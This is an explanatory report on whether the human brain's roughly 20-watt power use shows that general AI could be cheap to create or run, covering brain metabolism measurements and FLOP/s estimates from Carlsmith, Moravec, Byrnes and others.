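# The human brain's twenty watts as evidence that general intelligence can be cheap

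## The argument and the terms it uses

An adult human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power a small laptop draws. With that power, people learn languages, prove theorems, run companies and take up kinds of work that did not exist when they were born. An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, including learning new kinds of work. The largest AI models of the 2020s are trained in data centers that draw millions of times as much power as a brain. Some writers conclude from this contrast that general intelligence needs little computation, and that a small group with ordinary chips could one day build an AGI.

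That conclusion would matter to governments as much as to engineers, since a regulator who plans to control AGI by monitoring large data centers is assuming that AGI will need them. Judging whether it follows from the brain's 20 watts requires some terms from physics, computing and neuroscience.

### Energy, computation and brains

A watt is a rate of energy use, equal to one joule of energy per second, so the total energy used also depends on the length of time. A brain at 20 watts uses about 1.7 million joules in a day. Over twenty years, or 6.3e8 seconds, it uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours, which would cost $350 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Twenty years of one brain at 20 watts, called an "upbringing" here, is a convenient unit of human learning.

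The "e" in 6.3e8 means "times ten to the power of", so 1e6 is a million and 1e14 is a hundred trillion. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Estimates about brains are often uncertain by one or two orders of magnitude, so a factor of two seldom changes a conclusion, while a factor of a thousand usually does.

The standard measure of computation is the floating point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these per second. A FLOP is an amount, like a joule, and FLOP/s is a rate, like a watt. Confusing the two can easily cause errors of many orders of magnitude. Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gives the speed of Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, as 8.3e13 FLOP/s. Older writers counted instructions or "calculations"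 per second, often in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and these counts are roughly comparable to FLOP/s.

A neuron is a nerve cell that signals by sending a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, which affects other neurons through junctions called synapses. The brain has somewhat under 1e11 neurons and about 1e14 synapses. A typical neuron fires at most perhaps 200 times per second, as Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), while a chip's clock ticks about a billion times per second.

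The brain FLOP estimate, F, is an estimate of the FLOP/s that would be enough for a computer to match the brain's performance, given the right software. It is not a count of operations in the brain, which doesn't literally perform FLOPs. The fullest attempt to estimate F is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith warns that a computer with F FLOP/s might still fall short, because it also has to store the information it needs and move it to the right place in time to keep its arithmetic units working.

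Training is the computation that produces a model, and running is the computation done each time someone uses it. Training can take far more computation than a single run. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 1e10 FLOP to label one picture but took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

The last distinction is between an algorithm, meaning the procedure, and its substrate, meaning the physical material and layout that carry it out. The same job can take very different amounts of computation depending on how well the procedure suits the machine. Byrnes gives the example of multiplying two numbers on a laptop. The processor can multiply them directly in a few clock cycles, or it can simulate, transistor by transistor, a pocket calculator multiplying them. Both methods give the right answer, but the simulation is orders of magnitude slower.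 His real-world example is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that generally ran at 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to make a perfectly faithful software copy of it run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which had a thousand times the clock speed, although less exact copies had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. By analogy, imitating neurons in detail should take far more computation than running the brain's learning procedure in a form that suits chips, provided somebody knows what the procedure is.

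The brain's advantage can also come from its substrate. A synapse both stores information and computes with it, while a graphics card keeps most of its data in separate memory and spends time and energy fetching it. Owners of digital chips could adopt a better algorithm as soon as it was published, but they cannot turn their chips into brain tissue. So it matters a great deal how much of the brain's advantage comes from its algorithm and how much from its substrate. The hardware factor is how many times more computation the brain gets from a joule than a chip does. The compute factor is how many times more computation a training run uses than an upbringing. Their product is the ratio of the training run's energy to the upbringing's.

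### Three versions of the argument

The phrase "the brain runs on 20 watts" turns up in support of three claims of rising strength:

(a) General intelligence on 20 watts is physically possible.

(b) A finished AGI can therefore run on cheap hardware.

(c) A small actor can therefore create an AGI cheaply. A "small actor" here is a group that can spend up to about $10 million or rent about 1,000 AI chips.

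General intelligence can physically run on about twenty watts, since several billion human brains already do. No law of nature, then, requires it to use a lot of energy. This doesn't establish how much energy it would need on a digital chip, and concluding that it would be cheap to run requires two more inferences.

One step in the argument goes from watts to operations. But we can infer almost nothing about how much computing a system does from its power use alone. Yudkowsky illustrates this by asking whether AGI should arrive once technology can supply 20 watts to a computer, which it obviously should not. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, and finds a range from 1e13 to 1e17 plausible. At 20 watts, that range implies that the brain does the equivalent of anywhere from 5e11 to 5e15 FLOP per joule. Physics supplies a loose ceiling on F, but any closer estimate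 has to come from neuroscience or from comparison with existing programs.

The other inference goes from brain to chips. Even if F were known and a cheap card could reach it, the card would still need enough memory and fast enough access to it. Byrnes first argued that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of useful information, which a gaming card could hold. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him that some people memorize thousands of books. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) counts synapses instead and arrives at a much larger memory requirement. It estimates that one graphics processor can do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized circuit at brain speed but has less than a thousandth of the memory needed. About 1,000 processors together could hold the circuit, and could then run 1,000 copies of it at once. On those numbers each copy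 is fairly cheap, but running even one requires about 1,000 processors.

Concluding that an AGI would also be cheap to create requires two further inferences. The first is from running to learning, and it depends on how much computation learning takes. Byrnes observes that raising a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer uses about 20 times the computation of one year of that engineer's work. He contrasts this with an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, that the same ratio for AI might be several hundred million. Suppose that one card runs an AGI at human speed and that training divides perfectly among many cards. If training takes as much computation as 20 years of running, 1,000 cards finish in about a week. If it takes as much as 300 million years of running, they need 300,000 years. An AGI could thus be cheap to run but need far more computation to train than a small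 actor could obtain. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected a similar division, with large computers at the factory doing the learning and modest processors in the robots running copies of the result.

Copying also means a small actor might not need to train anything. Byrnes expects the parameters of a trained AGI to leak sooner or later, after which many groups could run and modify it, however much it had cost to make. That would be a serious matter for governance, but it doesn't support the claim that AGI can be created cheaply, because somebody else has paid for the training.

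The argument also takes a step from an algorithm's existence to someone finding it. The brain proves that at least one procedure turns an upbringing into general intelligence, but it does not come with a description of that procedure. The electricity for a final, successful training run might cost a few hundred dollars, but the search for the right procedure might still take decades of failed attempts, which that figure excludes. This inference seems the hardest to quantify, and a reader who has accepted the earlier ones can easily overlook it.

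### Forecasts from the brain, and the present positions

The dispute predates today's chips. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, held that the computers of his day were already adequate and that the field lacked ideas. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, remembers him joking that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Decades later, in *Basic Questions*, McCarthy still thought that computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough, if only people had known how to program them.

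Moravec was McCarthy's student and came to the opposite view while trying to make a mainframe see. He estimated the brain's computing power at about 1e12 operations per second in the 1970s, 1e13 in the 1980s, and 1e14 in the 1990s. He based the last estimate on the retina, whose function robot vision programs can roughly reproduce. Performing a million edge and motion detections ten times per second, at 100 instructions each, takes 1e9 instructions per second. He assumed the brain was 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 1e14, and predicted that cheap machines of that power would appear in the 2020s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a higher estimate. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, gives around 2023 as the date when $1,000 would buy 1e16 calculations per second. In a 2001 reply quoted in *Is Ray Kurzweil's prediction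 accuracy still being tracked?*, he expected the software about ten years after the hardware, around 2030.

Moravec's forecast held up well for chips. At the precision Byrnes quotes, the RTX 4090 comes close to Moravec's 1e14 operations per second, though it falls about a hundredfold short of Kurzweil's figure. But small actors had hardware that met Moravec's earlier estimate of 1e13 long before that. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and, as Moravec reports, measured more than 1e13 operations per second. This did not lead to AGI. Perhaps 1e13 was too low, or perhaps the machine was adequate and nobody knew what to run on it or how to train it. We can't tell which from this episode, but it does show that matching an estimate of the brain's computing power is not enough to produce AGI.

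Yudkowsky takes McCarthy's side of that old argument and goes further. In an exchange that Byrnes quotes, he says he would not be surprised if human ingenuity eventually topped out at "AGI on a home computer from 1995." People often quote this without the next sentence, where he says he does not know whether getting close would take a hundred years or a thousand. The remark is a guess about the limit of good programming, and Byrnes knows of no written justification for it. Yudkowsky does not base it on the 20 watts, since he rejects forecasts of when AGI will arrive that are based on the brain's use of resources. His confidence that a mind could need less computation than a brain comes partly from the fact that chips can perform long chains of steps quickly and neurons cannot.

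Byrnes gives a 75 percent chance that a single gaming PC with an RTX 4090 can run an AGI at human speed with the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann, assuming that people already know how to build such a system and have had a few years to make it efficient. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that something like one consumer graphics card could also train it from scratch, using a learning algorithm that nobody has yet discovered. This is about the strongest version anyone defends of the claim that creating general intelligence can take little computing power.

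Cannell thinks the brain is already close to the practical physical limits on computation. If so, its 20 watts are evidence of superb engineering and give much less reason to expect the same performance from ordinary chips. Cannell infers that AGI becomes feasible only when conventional chips are near the end of their improvement, leaving little room for rapid gains afterward.

People who expect scaling to continue think large training runs will remain decisive, because more computation has kept producing more capable models and they see today's language models as on a continuous path to AGI and beyond. Byrnes, who disagrees with them, estimates that they make up probably more than 95 percent of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance. Their view is compatible with AGI that is cheap to run, but it implies that a small actor could not afford to train one, and perhaps also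 that a small actor would gain little from a modest AGI when larger companies own much stronger ones.

This report starts with how physiologists measure the brain's 20 watts and what the figure includes. It then converts the figure into FLOP/s, compares the energy needed to run a brain with the energy needed to run an AI model, and explains the physical reasons for the gap. The next part covers learning, including what share of the resources it requires is due to hardware and what share to the algorithm, what evolution and culture supply before and during an upbringing, and what evidence there is that a much better learning algorithm exists. We need all of this to estimate what an attempt to build general intelligence would cost a small actor using digital chips, and to decide how much of that cost we could have predicted from the 20 watts.

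## Measuring the brain's power use

Physiologists measure the brain's power use indirectly, from the fuel it consumes. Nearly all of that fuel is glucose, which brain cells burn with oxygen. The brain stores very little of either, so it takes them from the blood at close to the rate it uses them.

### From blood samples to watts

Kety and Schmidt (1948), in *The Nitrous Oxide Method for the Quantitative Determination of Cerebral Blood Flow*, described how to make the measurement in living people. Their subjects breathed air containing 15 percent nitrous oxide for ten minutes while the experimenters drew timed blood samples from an artery and from the internal jugular vein, which drains the brain. Brain tissue absorbs nitrous oxide but doesn't consume it. The amount in the brain therefore equals the amount the arteries have delivered minus the amount the veins have carried away. After ten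 minutes the brain and the blood leaving it are in equilibrium, so the concentration in the vein also gives the concentration in the brain. The blood flow through 100 grams of brain per minute is then

flow = 100 × S × V / ∫(A − V) dt

where A and V are the concentrations in the artery and the vein, the integral runs over the ten minutes, and the V on top is the final value. S is the ratio of the gas's solubility in brain to its solubility in blood, which is very close to 1. Multiplying the flow by the oxygen that the blood loses on its way through gives the brain's oxygen consumption.

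The method depends on blood from one jugular vein representing the whole brain. Kety and Schmidt sampled the left and right jugular veins of ten patients at the same time, and the two sides differed by little more than repeat measurements on the same side. They also injected dye into an artery that supplies the face and scalp, and found that on average only 2.6 percent of the sampled blood came from outside the brain.

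In healthy young men, they found that 100 grams of brain used 3.3 milliliters of oxygen a minute. Kennedy and Sokoloff (1957), in *An Adaptation of the Nitrous Oxide Method*, later tested a modified version of the method on twelve young men and got 4.2 milliliters, but could not explain the difference. The modification was probably not to blame, because Sokoloff then got similarly high values with the original technique.

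Oxygen use can be converted to watts because the body releases about 4.8 kilocalories of food energy for each liter of oxygen it consumes, or 20 joules per milliliter. BioNumbers' *Average rate of oxygen consumption of the brain*, an entry in a Harvard database of biological quantities, cites Sokoloff's later average of 3.5 milliliters per 100 grams a minute. At that rate, a 1,400-gram brain would use 49 milliliters of oxygen a minute, or about 980 joules a minute, which is 16 watts.

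Estimating the brain's power use from glucose gives a higher figure than estimating it from oxygen. BioNumbers' *Relationship between oxygen and glucose metabolism in normal young adult human brain* quotes Sokoloff's figures of 156 micromoles of oxygen and 31 of glucose per 100 grams a minute. Burning one molecule of glucose takes six of oxygen, so that much oxygen can burn only 26 micromoles of glucose. The brain takes up the other 5 without fully burning them. Treating all 31 as burned gives about 20 watts.

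| Measurement in young adults | Rate per 100 g per minute | Power of a 1,400 g brain |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen, Kety and Schmidt | 3.3 ml | 15.5 W |
| Oxygen, Sokoloff's average in BioNumbers | 3.5 ml | 16.4 W |
| Oxygen, Kennedy and Sokoloff | 4.2 ml | 19.7 W |
| Glucose, Sokoloff's figure in BioNumbers | 31 µmol | 20.3 W |

This accounts for most of the spread in published values, which usually fall between 15 and 20 watts. Higher figures can come from applying a percentage to the wrong total. Sokoloff's 49 milliliters is almost 20 percent of the oxygen a young adult uses at complete rest, which implies that the resting body uses about 84 watts and the brain about 16. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* says the brain uses 20 to 25 percent of the body's energy intake. A quarter of 100 watts for the whole body would be 25 watts, but the same work gives the brain only 20.

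At the low end, *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* puts the brain at about 12 watts. That would require 2.6 milliliters of oxygen per 100 grams per minute, which matches the lowest single reading among the patients on whom Kety and Schmidt tested their method, but none of the averages. Twenty watts is therefore a slightly high round number, but the difference between 15 and 20 hardly matters for an argument about orders of magnitude.

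### Childhood

The brain grows during childhood, so an adult figure might be misleading for the power it uses over an upbringing. Kennedy and Sokoloff developed their version of the method to measure children. They replaced the anesthesia mask with a clear plastic dome and projected films on the ceiling to keep the children calm. Nine children between 3 and 11 completed the procedure. Another 35 stopped cooperating, usually just before the needles were inserted.

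The nine children averaged 5.2 milliliters of oxygen per minute for every 100 grams of brain, a quarter more than the young men. At that rate, a typical five-year-old's 1,200-gram brain uses 62 milliliters a minute, half of what the whole body uses at rest. That is about 21 watts for the brain and 42 for the body.

Later estimates of the brain's share of resting metabolism differ. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* gives 87 percent for a newborn, 44 percent at age five, and 20 to 25 percent for adults. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* combines brain scans from birth to adulthood and finds a childhood peak of 66 percent of resting metabolism, or 43 percent of the child's daily energy use. As with adults, the estimates probably differ partly because one counts glucose and the other counts oxygen.

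These shares are high mainly because children's bodies are small. A five-year-old's brain draws about as many watts as an adult's. A newborn's brain must draw much less, since a newborn's whole body uses under 20 watts, but the brain grows quickly, so 20 watts is a fair average for the whole upbringing.

### Where the energy goes

Brain cells use glucose to make ATP, the molecule that powers nearly everything else they do. They use some of it for upkeep, such as replacing worn-out parts, and some to maintain the resting potential, the voltage across a neuron's membrane that keeps it ready to fire. The rest powers signaling, which involves sending spikes, releasing chemical transmitters at synapses, and pumping out the ions that flow into the receiving neuron.

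Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, report that signaling uses about 70 percent of the energy in gray matter, which contains the cell bodies and most synapses, but only 18 percent in white matter, which is mainly long-distance wiring. Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, say that about half of the whole brain's energy goes directly to processing information. To find out which upkeep processes use the rest, they blocked one process at a time in slices of young rat brain and measured how far oxygen use fell. Rebuilding the two main components of the cells' internal skeleton accounted for 25 and 22 percent of oxygen use, and making fats for 18 percent. Making proteins used surprisingly little. These percentages don't carry over directly to a living person because they come from slices in a dish,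 not a working brain.

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, found a much smaller share for signaling in the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He started with the cortex's measured glucose use, 44 percent of the whole brain's. After he subtracted the energy for upkeep and for maintaining resting potentials, only 13 percent remained to reverse the ion flows that spikes cause. He estimated that a single spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, so the remainder could support an average of only 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) gives an average of 4 per second, 25 times as many. Lennie's result is what remains after subtracting two much larger quantities, and it rose to 0.94 when he changed several assumptions together to favor a higher rate. The average firing rate is therefore quite uncertain, and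 so is any estimate of the brain's computation that multiplies the number of synapses by that rate.

Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, divided the cortex's energy use differently, separating computation from communication. They started from the brain's glucose supply, deducted the energy that cells lose as heat in making ATP, and calculated the energy used by the remaining processes from the physics of neurons and synapses. They define computation as the adding up of inputs from many synapses in the receiving neuron until it fires, and communication as the spikes that travel along the neuron's output fiber and the release of transmitter at the far end. They found that computation in the cortex uses about 0.1 watts of ATP and communication about 3.5 watts.

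Lennie's older energy budget also gives a low figure for computation. He attributes 52 percent of the energy a spike uses to its effects on receiving neurons. Taking 44 percent of 20 watts, then 13 percent of that, then 52 percent of the result, gives 0.6 watts of glucose, or roughly 0.3 watts of ATP. The two estimates differ by a factor of three, but in both, computing at synapses uses a tiny part of the 20 watts.

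The brain needs more than 0.1 watts to think, because that figure excludes the energy used to keep neurons alive and ready and to get signals to them. A chip's power rating includes the equivalents, such as the current that leaks through idle transistors and the energy used to move data, so the two figures aren't comparable. A fair comparison with the 0.1 watts would count only the power that the chip's arithmetic circuits use.

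### The cost of mental effort

Jamadar and colleagues estimate that a demanding task raises the brain's power use by about 5 percent, or 1 watt in 20. The increase can be much larger in the regions that do the work, but other regions become less active at the same time. According to *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap* (2025), the few studies that measured glucose use across the whole brain found anything from no significant change to a rise of about 10 percent. The same review reports that laboratory measurements of professional chess players during a match found no significant increase in energy use over sitting and resting, despite the popular belief that players burn 6,000 kilocalories a day at tournaments. This evidence is limited because few experiments have kept volunteers at difficult mental work for hours, as Scientific American's *Does Thinking Really Hard Burn More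 Calories?* points out.

Of the 20 watts the brain uses during mathematics, 1 watt is the extra power for the task. That increase is measured against a brain that is already busy, because people who aren't working on a problem still daydream, remember and plan, and their brains consolidate memories and track the world around them. Only the full 20 watts is comparable with the power of a machine that does the same work, since the brain can't switch off most of its baseline activity and still do mathematics.

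### Brain or body

An adult's whole body uses about 100 watts averaged over an ordinary day, five times as much as the brain. Whether to compare a machine with the brain or with the whole body depends on the question being asked.

The case for counting only the brain's power is that the brain does the thinking. Most of the body's other 80 watts goes to muscles, digestion and other functions that an artificial intelligence wouldn't need, so those functions don't belong in a comparison of how efficiently neurons and transistors compute.

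However, a brain can't work alone. According to *The blood-brain barrier*, the lungs and gut supply its fuel on demand through the blood, and brain damage begins about five minutes after the heart stops. The body also cools the brain, and its senses and limbs provide much of what the brain learns from. But some of the brain's 20 watts serves the body. Jordan Theriault, a neuroscientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the brain spends most of its energy managing the body and getting it through a complicated environment. If he is right, a brain that only had to do intellectual work might need less than 20 watts, but nobody has measured how much less.

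Either boundary is defensible if the machine's power is measured the same way. A chip corresponds roughly to a brain, and a data center, with its cooling, power supplies and networks, corresponds roughly to a whole person. Suppose a chip draws 500 watts and its share of the data center's other equipment draws another 500. The chip uses 25 times as much power as a brain, and the chip with its supporting equipment uses 10 times as much as a person. Comparing the full 1,000 watts with a brain alone gives a ratio of 50, while comparing the chip alone with a whole person gives 5, a tenfold difference for the same hardware and the same person.

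Published comparisons often make the first kind of mismatch. Jamadar and colleagues compare a 17-watt brain with a computing cluster of about 2 megawatts, which they describe as using up to six orders of magnitude more power. The ratio is about 120,000, or five orders of magnitude, and would be 20,000 for a whole person using 100 watts. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* compares a 12-watt brain with Frontier, a supercomputer that draws 21 megawatts. That ratio is 1.75 million, and would be 210,000 for a whole person. None of these ratios measures efficiency, because large computers run many jobs for many people and nobody has shown that all of that work equals one brain's.

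### The energy of an upbringing

Over a 20-year upbringing, or 6.3e8 seconds, a brain running at 20 watts uses 20 × 6.3e8 = 1.3e10 joules. At 3.6e9 joules per megawatt-hour, that is about 3.5 megawatt-hours. At 15 watts, it would use 2.6 megawatt-hours.

For the whole body at 100 watts, the same calculation gives 6.3e10 joules, or 17.5 megawatt-hours. That is somewhat too high, because children use less energy. If a five-year-old's brain draws 21 watts and uses 43 percent of the body's daily energy, the whole body averages about 50 watts. If we assume 50 watts for the first ten years and 100 for the next ten, the total is about 13 megawatt-hours. These figures exclude the energy used by parents and teachers.

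Expressing the brain's energy use as a total in megawatt-hours helps to avoid the common error of comparing an amount of energy with a rate. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* contrasts the more than 1,000 megawatt-hours used to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, with the brain's 20 watts. Over twenty years, a brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours, so training GPT-3 took as much energy as roughly 290 brains use in that time, or about 60 whole bodies at 100 watts each.

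## Estimating the brain's computation in FLOP per second

The brain FLOP estimate, F, has to come from evidence other than the brain's power use, which doesn't determine how much computing it does. The higher F is, the more of the brain's advantage comes from its hardware and the less from its algorithm. If new evidence raised F tenfold, the brain would get ten times as much computation from each joule, so the hardware factor would rise tenfold. An upbringing would also contain ten times as much computation, so the compute factor would fall to a tenth. The product of the two factors is a ratio of energies and would stay the same.

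Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. He added up the computation needed to model neurons and synapses, scaled up from existing programs that roughly do the work of parts of the brain, used physics to look for an upper limit, and compared the brain's internal communication with that of computers. He puts the most weight on the first method and describes all the results as back-of-the-envelope calculations.

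### What counts as enough

Carlsmith (2020) compares such an estimate to planning a bridge in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter companion to the full report. A builder wants to put a brick bridge across a river where the only existing bridge is steel. The builder works out how many bricks could do the job of the steel, and might conclude that 100,000 would be enough. But the steel bridge contains no bricks, and a better design might need far fewer.

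F is likewise an estimate of how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer. Restating an F of 1e15 as "the brain performs 1e15 FLOP per second" presents the estimate as a measurement of the brain that nobody has made.

It is also easier to show that an amount of computation is enough for a task than to show that it is necessary. A working program is proof that the FLOP/s it uses are enough, but no observation of a brain could rule out a program that needs fewer.

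### Counting spikes and synapses

Carlsmith's main method, which he calls the mechanistic method, starts from the signals cells send one another. Events inside a cell can affect what a person says or does only by changing those signals. A model that reproduced every cell's signals could therefore perform the brain's tasks even if it left out most of the chemistry.

Most of the signals are spikes arriving at synapses, so the basic calculation is

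FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

The low and high columns below are Carlsmith's. The middle column takes values about halfway between them on a logarithmic scale.

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1e14 | 3e14 | 1e15 |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 1e13 | about 1e15 | 1e17 |

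Multiplying 1e11 neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each gives 1e14 to 1e15 synapses. This estimate is uncertain because synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death.

The firing rate is harder to estimate. Recordings from living animals usually show between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, but electrodes tend to detect the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that recordings miss them. Carlsmith therefore relies mainly on energy budgets such as Lennie's, which put the average below 1 spike per second. Many older estimates assumed about 100. In 1999, Kurzweil multiplied 1e14 connections by 200 calculations per second and got 2e16. The same number of connections at 0.1 to 1 spikes per second gives 1e13 to 1e14.

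The low figure of one FLOP per spike is based on counting each spike as a single addition. When a spike arrives, the receiving neuron's voltage moves up or down by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. The addition needn't be precise. One study found that a synapse's strength carries at least 4.7 bits of information, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32 bits. The high figure of 100 allows for effects that a single addition leaves out. The largest is the rise and fade of a synapse's influence over about 20 milliseconds as ion channels open and close, which the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated at 40 FLOP per spike.

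All of this assumes that modeling a synapse takes no computation between spikes. Many simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. At 1,000 steps per second, 1e14 to 1e15 synapses need 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. A commenter on Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* used this method, multiplying 68 billion neurons by 1,000 connections and 1,000 updates per second to get 6.8e16. Using 0.1 to 1 spikes per second instead of 1,000 updates gives 6.8e12 to 6.8e13. When two published estimates differ by a factor of a thousand or more, one of the first things to check is whether one counts time steps and the other counts spikes.

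### Modeling the neuron

A model of the brain also has to calculate how the receiving neuron adds up its inputs and fires when its voltage crosses a threshold. The brain has at least a thousand synapses for every neuron. But a model may have to update each neuron 1,000 times per second, while the average synapse receives at most about one spike per second, so updating the neurons would take about as much computation as processing the spikes at the synapses.

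Neuroscientists use neuron models that vary widely in complexity. The units in artificial neural networks are the simplest. A typical unit adds up its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. Eugene Izhikevich's model uses two equations and reproduces the main firing patterns of real neurons. The classic Hodgkin-Huxley model uses more equations to follow the flow of different ions through the cell's membrane.

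| Neuron model | FLOP per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial neural network unit | 1 | 100 | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1,000 | 1.3e15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 120 | 10,000 | 1.2e17 |

Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more detailed than necessary and uses it for his high estimate. The neuron calculation therefore gives about the same range as the synapse calculation, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP per second.

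He doesn't think learning widens the range. A classic learning rule, which changes a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it, takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the usual method for training artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. Larger changes are too rare to matter much. Over two weeks, adult mice in one study lost and regrew only 3 to 5 percent of the spines that carry many of their synapses. He also doesn't expect other kinds of signaling to add much. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, so they would at most double the total if each took as much computation to model as a neuron.

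The range depends on the assumption that simple neuron models are adequate. Some of them predict spikes well. One simple model predicted 96 percent of a much more detailed model's spikes to within 2 milliseconds. In tests on real pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, simple models predicted 60 to 82 percent of the spikes that were predictable. But these tests used cells in a dish and injected current into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites, the branches where most inputs arrive.

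It's also unclear how accurate a model has to be, because nobody knows what most neurons contribute to a task. Carlsmith points out that someone could predict the volume and turn-taking of a conversation quite well without being able to produce one meaningful sentence. In the few circuits whose function is known, precision can matter surprisingly little. For example, about 30 neurons produce the rhythms that move the stomach muscles of crabs and their relatives, and simulations with very different synapse strengths produce nearly the same rhythm.

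### Arguments for a higher figure

The best evidence for a much higher F comes from a study of a single neuron. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to imitate a detailed computer model of one pyramidal neuron, millisecond by millisecond. They needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each, which explained 94.6 percent of the variation in the cell body's voltage. When they removed the effects of NMDA receptors, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

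Carlsmith estimated how much computation the large network requires. Its first layer performs about 5.7 million multiplications per simulated millisecond, and the other six together perform about 3.4 million. With one addition per multiplication, the total is roughly 2e7 FLOP per millisecond, or 2e10 FLOP/s. A brain of 1e11 such neurons would need 2e21 FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of his range.

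This result shows that a pyramidal neuron may be hard to predict, but that doesn't make it a powerful computer. Carlsmith compares it to a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues also regarded their network as an upper bound and thought a much smaller one might do as well. As a more direct test, they proposed teaching a living neuron a task that a network like theirs can learn, such as recognizing handwritten digits. If one neuron could do that, simple models would be badly wrong. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who was advising Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith he was very skeptical that it could.

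Dettmers had reached a similar figure in 2015 by adding up possible computations in dendrites and other parts of the neuron. His total was 1.075e21 FLOP/s, almost two million times what he thought the fastest computer of 2013 could achieve in practice. The two estimates aren't fully independent, since both assume that a neuron does far more than add up its inputs. If that assumption is wrong, both are probably much too high.

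Dario Amodei, another adviser to Open Philanthropy at the time, gave a reason to doubt that dendrites add so much. Dendrites branch like a tree, and each branch can do little more than add up its inputs and transform the total before passing it on. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, an addition takes 1 FLOP and a transformation takes 10. A neuron without branches needs 1,010 FLOP for one update. Splitting the inputs among ten branches raises that only to 1,120. Since a tree can't have more branching points than inputs, the total can rise at most about elevenfold. The argument is weaker for an estimate that counts only spikes, because updating hundreds of branches every millisecond could still multiply the total by 100 or more.

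Estimates of the computation needed to simulate a whole brain are also high. In 2009 Ananthanarayanan and colleagues estimated that simulating a human brain in real time would take more than 1e18 FLOP/s. Henry Markram, who led a large European effort to simulate the brain, gave about 1e18 for a very detailed simulation and later about 4e29 for one that follows individual molecules. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's estimates run from 1e15 to 1e43, depending on the level of detail. Adding more detail can always raise the estimate, and none of these figures shows how much of that detail a brain needs in order to think.

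The main obstacle to simulating small nervous systems has been a lack of knowledge about how their neurons behave, rather than a lack of computing power. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Hodgkin-Huxley models of all 302 would take about 4e8 FLOP/s, less than a hundred-thousandth of what a gaming card can do. Yet Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of what its nervous system does.

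### Scaling up from vision

Carlsmith's second method, the functional one, starts from a task that part of the brain performs, which avoids the question of how much biological detail to include. Moravec's retina estimate took the same approach but covered only edge and motion detection. The retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash doesn't appear, and adjusts to changes in light.

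More recent programs try to reproduce the retina's output, the spikes that about a million ganglion cells send down the optic nerve. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a network on salamander cells in 2019, and its predictions came close to the limit set by the cells' variability. Batty and colleagues trained another network on primate cells in 2017. Carlsmith estimates that covering a whole human retina would take about 1e13 FLOP/s with the salamander network and 1e14 with the primate network, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure of 1e9.

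These estimates depend heavily on how many cells share one network. The salamander network uses about 2e10 FLOP to predict a single cell for one second. Most of that computation is in the early layers, whose output can be reused for many cells, so predicting 2,500 cells takes only 2.2e10 FLOP, or about 1e7 per cell. Sharing the network therefore lowers the estimate per cell by a factor of about 2,000, even though the retina is doing the same thing.

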